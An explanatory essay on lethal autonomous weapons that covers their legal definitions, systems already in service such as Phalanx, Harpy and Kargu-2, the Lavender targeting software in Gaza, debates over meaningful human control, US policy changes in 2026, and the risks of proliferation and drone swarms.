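# Lethal autonomous weapons: their risks, their spread and the attempt to regulate them

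## What is an autonomous weapon, and have any been used?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Navies have had guns of this kind since 1980 to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to deal with one by one. Cheap drones, small cameras and software that recognises objects have since brought the same ability to weapons that hunt vehicles on land and could hunt people. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, while campaigners call them "killer robots".

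Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 states parties make decisions by consensus. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want a pre-emptive ban. The United States does not support one, and has argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave states two more years to work out a possible accord, without committing to make it binding. Part of the difficulty is deciding which machines count as autonomous weapons.

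### A definition by function

The best-known definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The wording dates from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. The definition depends on a person's role in choosing the target, not on how sophisticated the technology is. It therefore covers a weapon with a crude seeker that picks its own target but excludes an advanced missile that flies itself to a target someone has already chosen.

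Military writers often express the same idea as a loop of decisions. With a human *in* the loop, a person chooses each target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon only carries out the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks after activation with nobody watching or able to stop it. Definitions differ on the middle category. The Congressional Research Service uses the term LAWS only for weapons with the human out of the loop, whereas the 2012 version of the directive, which Conn quoted in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016), included supervised weapons that an operator could override. The wider usage seems more sensible, since the usefulness of an override depends on how much time and information the supervisor has.

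The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is also blurred, because an operator may select "specific target groups" rather than individual targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person or the software selected those targets. The directive gives examples of a target group but no rule for how narrowly the operator must define it.

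In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has handled the subject since 2017, wrote its own description of an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 uses a looser phrase, "technological components operating together", and adds the condition that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

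In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examined the first change. The old wording left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the station, which is therefore not functionally part of the weapon. The Chair of the GGE told delegations that the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, different sensors may find the target on different days, and under the new wording it is hard to say in advance which pieces make up "the weapon".

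The words about loss of life cover weapons that could kill people, even if they were built for another purpose. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the Chair made this clear shortly before the adoption. He recorded that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, and that the group had declined proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A gun designed to stop missiles therefore falls within the description if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. The December draft had a similar effect, through a clause under which a weapon still counts when somebody uses it only to damage objects or to injure.

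He also addressed cases where people set the targets beforehand. A weapon is still a LAWS if they give it a category, such as tanks, and it determines which objects belong to that category and attacks them. The case is different when personnel have themselves picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. This distinction is close to the American one and has the same problem with the scattered tanks. It is the Chair's recorded understanding, and he called the whole paragraph a working characterisation.

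The GGE dropped the word "identify" from its draft definition in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the Chair restored it that December, adding a clause to address the worry that it would narrow the category of weapons covered. The worry was reasonable, because people always do some of the identifying when they define the type of target, build the profile that the sensor will look for and set how close a match must be. A state could therefore argue that its weapon does not "identify" anything by itself. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Sari recommended for this reason going back to "select and engage" and asking which parts of the selection people complete before launch and which parts they leave to the machine.

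### One machine, several classes

A weapon can become autonomous without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort once the drone has found a possible target, which puts the operator in the loop. If that approval step were switched off, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon.

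The two definitions may classify the Altius differently. Just Security interprets the American definition as covering only weapons that are both able and authorised to choose and attack targets by themselves, so the Altius, as its users reportedly operate it, is semi-autonomous. The Geneva definition depends only on capability. Read literally, it makes the Altius a LAWS whichever setting its owner chooses, along with any other drone whose software makes human approval optional. A photograph of the drone or its wreckage will not necessarily show outsiders which setting the crew chose.

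### Weapons already in service

By the functional test, autonomous weapons are more than forty years old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states adopted, entered service in 1980. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), during an engagement it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. The crew decide when to switch it to automatic and can make it hold fire. CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

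Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, links a radar to the ship's missiles and has several modes. In the more manual ones, the crew approve each engagement. In the most automatic one, they write rules beforehand that define a threat by such things as its speed, height and heading, and they decide when those rules apply. The system then identifies radar contacts that fit the rules and fires on them unless somebody stops it.

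Israel's Iron Dome defends towns against rockets. Commanders decide which areas to protect. The computer calculates where each rocket will land, ignores those heading for open ground and proposes interceptions for the rest. In most public accounts, an operator then has seconds to authorise the launch, which would make Iron Dome a human-in-the-loop system. If the operator can only veto a launch, it is a human-on-the-loop system.

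These defensive systems provoke little protest because they fire at objects, mostly missiles and rockets with nobody inside, and a crew supervises them. Sari adds that militaries have so far used automated weapons mainly against things that are military by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Phalanx still fits the definition, but these facts explain why many people who want a treaty do not have it in mind.

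The Israeli Harpy is a harder case because it searches for its target. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack, and Israel has had it since the early 1990s. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a radar that matches, but aborts if that radar stops transmitting. People have decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set the required confidence, but the weapon selects which radar to strike, where and when. Nobody approves the individual strike, so humans are out of the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

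Many people tolerate the Harpy because few civilian objects emit the signal of an air-defence radar. This reason does not apply to weapons that recognise targets by camera. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns the appearance of a type of target before the strike and then compares it with the image from its seeker. The software uses shape as a proxy for whether an object is a military objective. As Sari writes for the Lieber Institute, a rocket launcher is a military objective, but that does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

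### Kargu-2 in Libya

The case that made the subject famous involves the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter loitering munition made by the Turkish firm STM. Forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had it among their weapons in 2020, when they were driving back Khalifa Haftar's troops. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The panel added that these systems were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

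The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although headlines soon announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. It described how the weapons were set up, but did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. The missing data link does not prove that one did, since an operator may pick a target on the screen and let the drone finish the attack after the signal drops. The word "find" does suggest that the drone could look for targets itself, but one word in a report on an arms embargo is weak evidence that an autonomous weapon had killed someone for the first time.

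STM disputes that the drone acted autonomously. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish. That describes how STM intends customers to use the drone, so it is weaker than direct evidence of how a unit in Libya used it. Without flight logs or testimony from the operators, autonomous use in Libya remains possible but unproven.

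### Ukraine: the radio link and the last stretch

In Ukraine, the pressure towards autonomy comes from most drones' need for a continuous radio link, which lets a pilot fly them, see through their cameras and attack. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this link the tether and says that jamming, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth can cut it. A drone that loses the link usually falls or drifts away. CSIS estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, so each army has a strong reason to jam the other's signals and to make its own drones less dependent on a radio link.

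Terminal guidance is a modest remedy for losing the radio link between pilot and drone. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone through the final stretch. The link tends to fail during this stretch because the drone drops low behind trees and buildings and comes close to the enemy's jammers. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person has chosen the target. Both armies also avoid radio jamming without autonomy, by flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable.

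Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, went somewhat further. Just Security reported that operators still selected the final target groups by hand, but that each quadcopter could then adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera and software, and detonate on impact. Whether a human chose the target depends on how much choice the software had within each group. By mid-2026, CSIS described narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, as routine in Ukraine. Software that recognises a tank and draws a box around it for the pilot does part of the target selection but does not carry out the attack.

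The strongest candidate for a weapon that goes beyond this is Russia's V2U, a drone deployed in February 2025 that Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can operate where jamming has cut radio control, and reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved at any stage. If that is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under both the American and Geneva definitions. This account is uncertain because it comes from Russia's enemy, and because it is easier to tell from recovered electronics what a drone can do than whether a person had already picked its target on a given flight.

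CSIS says that, despite the marketing, nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on board the drone itself. Yet it also warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. These statements look contradictory, but they probably use different standards. Under CSIS's stricter standard, a drone given only a goal must plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target and choose how to strike. The official definitions are much broader. They cover a weapon that flies a route somebody else planned, then picks a truck and hits it, as the Harpy did with radars in the 1990s. The V2U can therefore meet the official definitions without meeting CSIS's stricter standard, and a government could use the stricter standard to deny having autonomous weapons.

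Other summaries differ in the same way. AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), wrote that countries are developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Activists at the November conference said more narrowly that drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out, ABC News reported. The activists' claim fits the public evidence on offensive drones, while AFP's broader claim is clearly true if Phalanx and Harpy are counted.

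### Gaza: when the software only recommends

Israel's targeting software in Gaza is not a weapon by the usual definitions. It is a decision-support system, which proposes targets, while people approve the attack and carry it out with ordinary bombs and missiles. Sari distinguishes such systems, which inform a decision to use force, from autonomous weapons, which apply the force themselves. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes Israel's reported use of such systems in Gaza and says the GGE's draft description would not cover them.

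The most detailed account comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call was based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and that at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. A second system, The Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets. The officers said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's output, found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and approved its use anyway. If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people had been marked by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

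The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to audit the system. But the two accounts differ more over how analysts used the software than over the software itself, and the testimony of six people who say they took part is serious evidence of how it was used.

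If they are right, a person approved every strike, so a human was formally in the loop, more so than with a Harpy, whose crew never see the individual target. But an officer with 20 seconds and no separate source of information can do little more than approve the target the machine selected, so the approval step records who is answerable but adds little judgement. The tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own checks is called automation bias. Under the GGE's December 2025 draft, states would be asked to guard against it, but only in LAWS.

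The officer reviewing Lavender's list could still refuse a target, whereas nobody can refuse one chosen by a Harpy already in the air. A slow, careful review of the same list would be a real check. The problem therefore lies in the conditions of the review as well as in the software, and a definition based only on whether a person intervened does not distinguish a careful review from a cursory one. CSIS would widen the American definition to include software that commands other weapons, if it can select and engage targets by itself. Lavender, as the officers described it, would still fall outside that definition because a person approved the targets.

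## What human control do law and ethics require?

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, limits whom and what an army may attack and how much harm it may cause to civilians. The diplomats who wrote those limits assumed that humans would apply them. Lawyers disagree about how far a machine may apply them in a person's place, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine should decide to kill even if it did so accurately.

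### What the law demands of an attacker

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 states parties. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept that the rules of distinction and proportionality bind them as customary law.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Applying it to a warship or a tank mostly means recognising the target, but people and objects can change status. An attacker may not target a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection for as long as he does so, and a baker's lorry becomes a lawful target while it carries shells to the front. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A weapon that targets people would therefore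 have to interpret behaviour as well as appearance, and hold fire when unsure, unless its user could send it somewhere such cases would not arise.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help estimate the harm by calculating how far a blast will reach and how many people are in a building. But the value of destroying the target depends on the commander's plan, and there is no common unit for weighing it against lives. A commander who knows where a bomb will land can make this judgement before launch, while one who releases a weapon to search for hours must make it for every attack that might follow. The Protocol also requires an attack to be called off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching,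 either the weapon must detect the change or its user must keep the mission so short and confined that a change is unlikely.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective fails this review outright. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need enough test results to predict how it will behave where the army plans to use it, and they may need to repeat the review after a software update. The rule's weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons, need not publish the result and answers to no outside inspector.

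All these duties fall on people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states explicitly that the law binds persons and imposes no obligations on weapons. On this view, a machine need not be able to judge proportionality, as long as the person who launches it can reasonably expect the attack to be lawful. That expectation depends heavily on where the machine is used as well as on the machine itself.

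### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example do not describe any real weapon. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in an area are combatants. A classifier, software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories, flags 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians.

| | Combatants | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 99 |
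| Not flagged | 5 | 9,801 |

The classifier sorts almost 99 per cent of the people correctly, but 99 of the 194 people it flags, or 51 per cent, are civilians. Civilians outnumber combatants 99 to one, so a 1 per cent error rate among civilians produces about as many flags as the combatants do. If half of the 10,000 people were combatants, it would flag 4,750 combatants and 50 civilians, and about 1 per cent of the flags would be wrong. In the original area, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten of the people flagged to be combatants.

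A commander therefore cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful from a test-range accuracy figure alone, because she also needs to know who will be there. The 10 per cent error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, the targeting software used in Gaza, is the share of checked names that were wrong, so it is a different measure from the 1 per cent here.

The calculation assumes that every flag leads to a shot, but an army could require a second check. An independent check with the same error rates would leave about 90 combatants and one civilian flagged, but checks are rarely independent, since whatever misleads one camera tends to mislead the next. The calculation also counts a combatant as a correct result even if he is surrendering. It has little bearing on weapons that attack objects, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, and it includes no error rate for human soldiers, who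 also shoot the wrong people.

### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent reported having mistreated them. He argued that a robot can wait until it is surer of the target, because it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge and need not shoot first to save itself. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

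The US government's March 2018 white paper on humanitarian benefits also cited more accurate targeting, munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, and software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians. These benefits are real, but many do not require a machine to choose the target. Terminal guidance makes a strike more precise after a person has picked the target, and a munition can deactivate itself regardless of who fired it.

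Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that machines lack the judgement Arkin's scheme needs. The Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer nothing to measure. Soldiers can use common sense about what people are doing and why. Sharkey also saw no way to compute proportionality. The ethical governor is vulnerable to his objection because it can only apply rules to what the sensors report. If the classifier labels a farmer a fighter, the machine will kill him, and its lack of emotion will not prevent the mistake.

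Software has improved greatly since 2012, and we can't rule out that a machine will one day be able to tell a farmer from a fighter. But Arkin's comparative claim requires evidence that a particular weapon makes fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers would in the same place, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. The survey shows only that the human standard can be low. Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards, so he and Sharkey disagreed less about what to do at the time than their arguments suggest.

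### Human dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro objected to autonomous killing even when the machine is accurate. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argued that killing can be justified only if a human being has considered the reasons for it, and that a machine applying a rule has not considered them. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria in 2013. He argued that an autonomous weapon treats its victim as data to process and leaves the victim no human being to appeal to for mercy.

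Critics answer that people killed in war have never received much individual consideration or respect. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider the men in it one by one, and a soldier who kills out of hatred does not respect his victims' dignity. Asaro's defenders can reply that the crew at least decided to attack that trench, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may have chosen only a description of what to attack. This difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks if the user confines the weapon to one trench for ten minutes.

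The dignity argument is hardest to defend when an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Refusing to use it would mean accepting more deaths so that a person makes each decision, and the people at risk might not choose that. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, concluded in a 2019 paper that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone. The dignity argument is most persuasive against weapons that target people and barely applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

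### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer may have warned the army that the machine could make such mistakes, and could not foresee what it would do after learning from experience. The commander did not choose the target and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody is responsible, and that using such weapons is therefore unethical.

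The usual reply is that commanders and states remain accountable. International law already makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, and the state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded town is at fault, whatever targets the weapon then selects. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

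This narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and a careful commander with a well-tested weapon has neither. If the weapon still kills a family, there may be no one who is guilty of a crime. The same is true when a guided bomb kills people because its fin jams, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. Sparrow, however, was writing about machines that make their own choices, which he thought different from a malfunction. Today's weapons match patterns, and a wrong match looks more like the jammed fin. Just Security raises a more practical problem with the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that has since scattered. If the drones search for the tanks and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

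A government can decree who will be held responsible for such a case, but whether that is fair depends on how much the person could know and do. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

Better technology could resolve much of Noel Sharkey's objection about distinction if it proved reliable in realistic tests. It could do less about proportionality, which is difficult partly because someone must decide how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify. Good records would help investigators trace a mistake, but a more capable machine would be harder to predict, which worsens Sparrow's problem of assigning responsibility. No improvement in accuracy would satisfy Asaro and Heyns, because they object to the absence of a human decision.

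### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy and wanted such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group in 2016, justified the word "meaningful" on the grounds that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. An officer who approves each name from Lavender in 20 seconds probably lacks meaningful control by this standard.

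The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because its supporters could mean different things by it. The strict reading requires a person to decide on each target. Noel Sharkey described five levels of control. At the first, a human finds and chooses the target. At the next three, software proposes targets, needs approval to attack, or allows only a short time for a veto. At the fifth, the machine does everything. Sharkey considered the veto inadequate because it makes attacking the default. The strict reading rules out the Harpy, and also Phalanx in automatic mode unless the rule makes an exception for defence against missiles.

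On a looser reading, people can exercise control through the weapon's design and the limits its user sets. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues proposed combining (1) limits on the weapon, such as its types of target and how long it operates, (2) limits on the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and (3) human supervision. A Harpy could meet this standard if its crew sent it for an hour over an area where only the enemy operates air-defence radars.

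The two readings can be hard to tell apart because "attack" has no fixed size. A commander who launches 50 drones at an airfield may be making one attack or 50. If it is one, she has controlled "each attack" by ordering the launch, and the strict reading requires no more of her than the loose one. A treaty that required control over each attack without defining "attack" would leave the main question open.

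The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract account in 2018. In their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and if its actions trace back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not act at the moment of the strike. The account connects control to the responsibility gap, but an army would still have to turn it into criteria that a weapons tester can check.

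### The American standard

The United States uses different words. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. An American paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

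The directive is more specific about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask for instructions. The design must account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must review the weapon at both stages.

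The directive requires realistic testing that allows for enemy countermeasures and looks for unanticipated behaviour. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if the military does not intend them to act autonomously in any mode. The directive does not let the military extend this category to weapons that attack a whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or drones against equipment are also exempt, such as Phalanx when it shoots down missiles. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon meant to attack people, but the deputy secretary of defence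 can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon. Just Security nonetheless thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. Both can be true, since the directive allows such a weapon only after approval and the Pentagon has not announced approving one. The Pentagon official's claim to NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" is harder to defend, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that work without one.

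In practice, the American standard resembles the looser reading of meaningful human control, with its limits on time and area. Its advantage is that named officials must check specific things. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the people who want the weapon decide what is appropriate. The directive is also internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days, to notify Congress of waivers, and to report annually until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

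### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for reliable and controllable AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this definition is hard to meet for a drone with no radio link, which is the kind that most needs autonomy.

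Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to warn that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might provoke such an accident so that allies would restrict American bases. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons, but thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

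Both chambers have drafted rules for the 2027 defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let people supervise and intervene, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The military would have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft specifies more required features than the directive does, but a weapon could have all of them and still give its operator only 20 seconds to think.

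The House Armed Services Committee addressed a different weakness with a provision that would extend the directive to software that recommends targets or plans attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision would cover decision-support systems like Lavender. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change" and noted that the Pentagon had relied heavily on such software in its war with Iran.

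Neither the directive nor the act appears to have been settled by early December 2026. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and there is no public text of an updated directive. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026), but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill that month over the Iran war. There is no public sign that either version has since become law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for organising a new command for autonomous warfare.

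In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts tried to combine the Americans' terms, "appropriate" and "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control". Its 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase has not become a binding rule, and the November 2026 conference left open whether any agreed text will bind states. Even if the phrase survives, governments could accept it and still disagree about whether a person must approve every target or whether it is enough to set the area and the time before launch.

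## Would autonomous weapons spread widely and make war more likely?

Even if every attack by autonomous weapons were lawful, the weapons could still make the world more dangerous, because thousands of armed groups might buy them or governments that own them might go to war more readily. Many AI researchers oppose autonomous weapons mainly for such reasons, and they first said so jointly in 2015.

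### Cheap weapons in many hands

The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which researchers released at an AI conference that July, predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that every significant military power could mass-produce them because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require rare and expensive materials. Sooner or later, it predicted, they would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The letter, which is hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, has more than 34,000 signatories and asks for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

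In 2018, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). Signatories included Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. The pledge binds only those who sign it, and nobody enforces it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries more about the number of weapons than about the quality of each one. In *Robots in war* (2016), he pointed out that a million Kalashnikovs can kill many people only if a million soldiers carry them. Today's drones have the same limit. According to CSIS, each small attack drone that hits a target takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air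 at once need 3,000 to 6,000 people, and a million would need more people than any army has. If the drones flew themselves and chose their own targets, the limit would be money and factory output.

This calculation somewhat overstates the reduction in personnel, because people still have to arm, transport and launch each drone. If one engineer could prepare ten drones in advance, an attack with 1,000 drones would take 100 engineers. That is far fewer than 3,000 people, but more than the "few people" Russell had in mind for a million weapons.

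UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records Russell's evidence to a House of Lords committee in June 2023. He said that small autonomous weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and that tens of thousands or millions of them could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb. The price looks too low for a machine with motors, a battery and a camera, since the small attack drones in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each. A million such drones would cost several hundred million dollars, which many states could afford but very few armed groups could.

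He also conceded that nobody can stop the software from spreading. A group like Islamic State could convert civilian drones, but at that small scale human pilots would do better than software. The danger he describes therefore depends on someone building the weapons in factories, and he wants a ban mainly to prevent that.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who studies drone warfare, thinks that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms already belong in the legal category of weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He defines a swarm as several drones that work together towards a shared goal. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argued that a swarm can exceed any death toll a definition might set, because its owner can always add drones, and that its software cannot reliably tell civilians from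 soldiers. If governments accepted this classification, the treaties that keep weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of space would cover swarms, and governments could also use the export controls they apply to chemical weapons.

As evidence of the scale swarms could reach, Kallenborn cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. Those drones were performing light shows, on planned routes with nobody trying to stop them. They demonstrate that a computer can coordinate thousands of machines, but not that the machines could find people who are hiding or shooting back. Kallenborn accepts that the harm would depend on the defences, and suggests that states might "just hang nets everywhere" if such weapons became common. In his longer study, he also concluded that swarms, unlike nuclear weapons, would probably be a poor strategic deterrent.

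Russell fears drones that can pick out victims by ethnicity, sex or age, while Kallenborn fears drones that may mistake a rake for a rifle. Either kind could be used to carry out a massacre, but better recognition software would make the drones Russell fears more dangerous and weaken Kallenborn's argument that swarms are indiscriminate.

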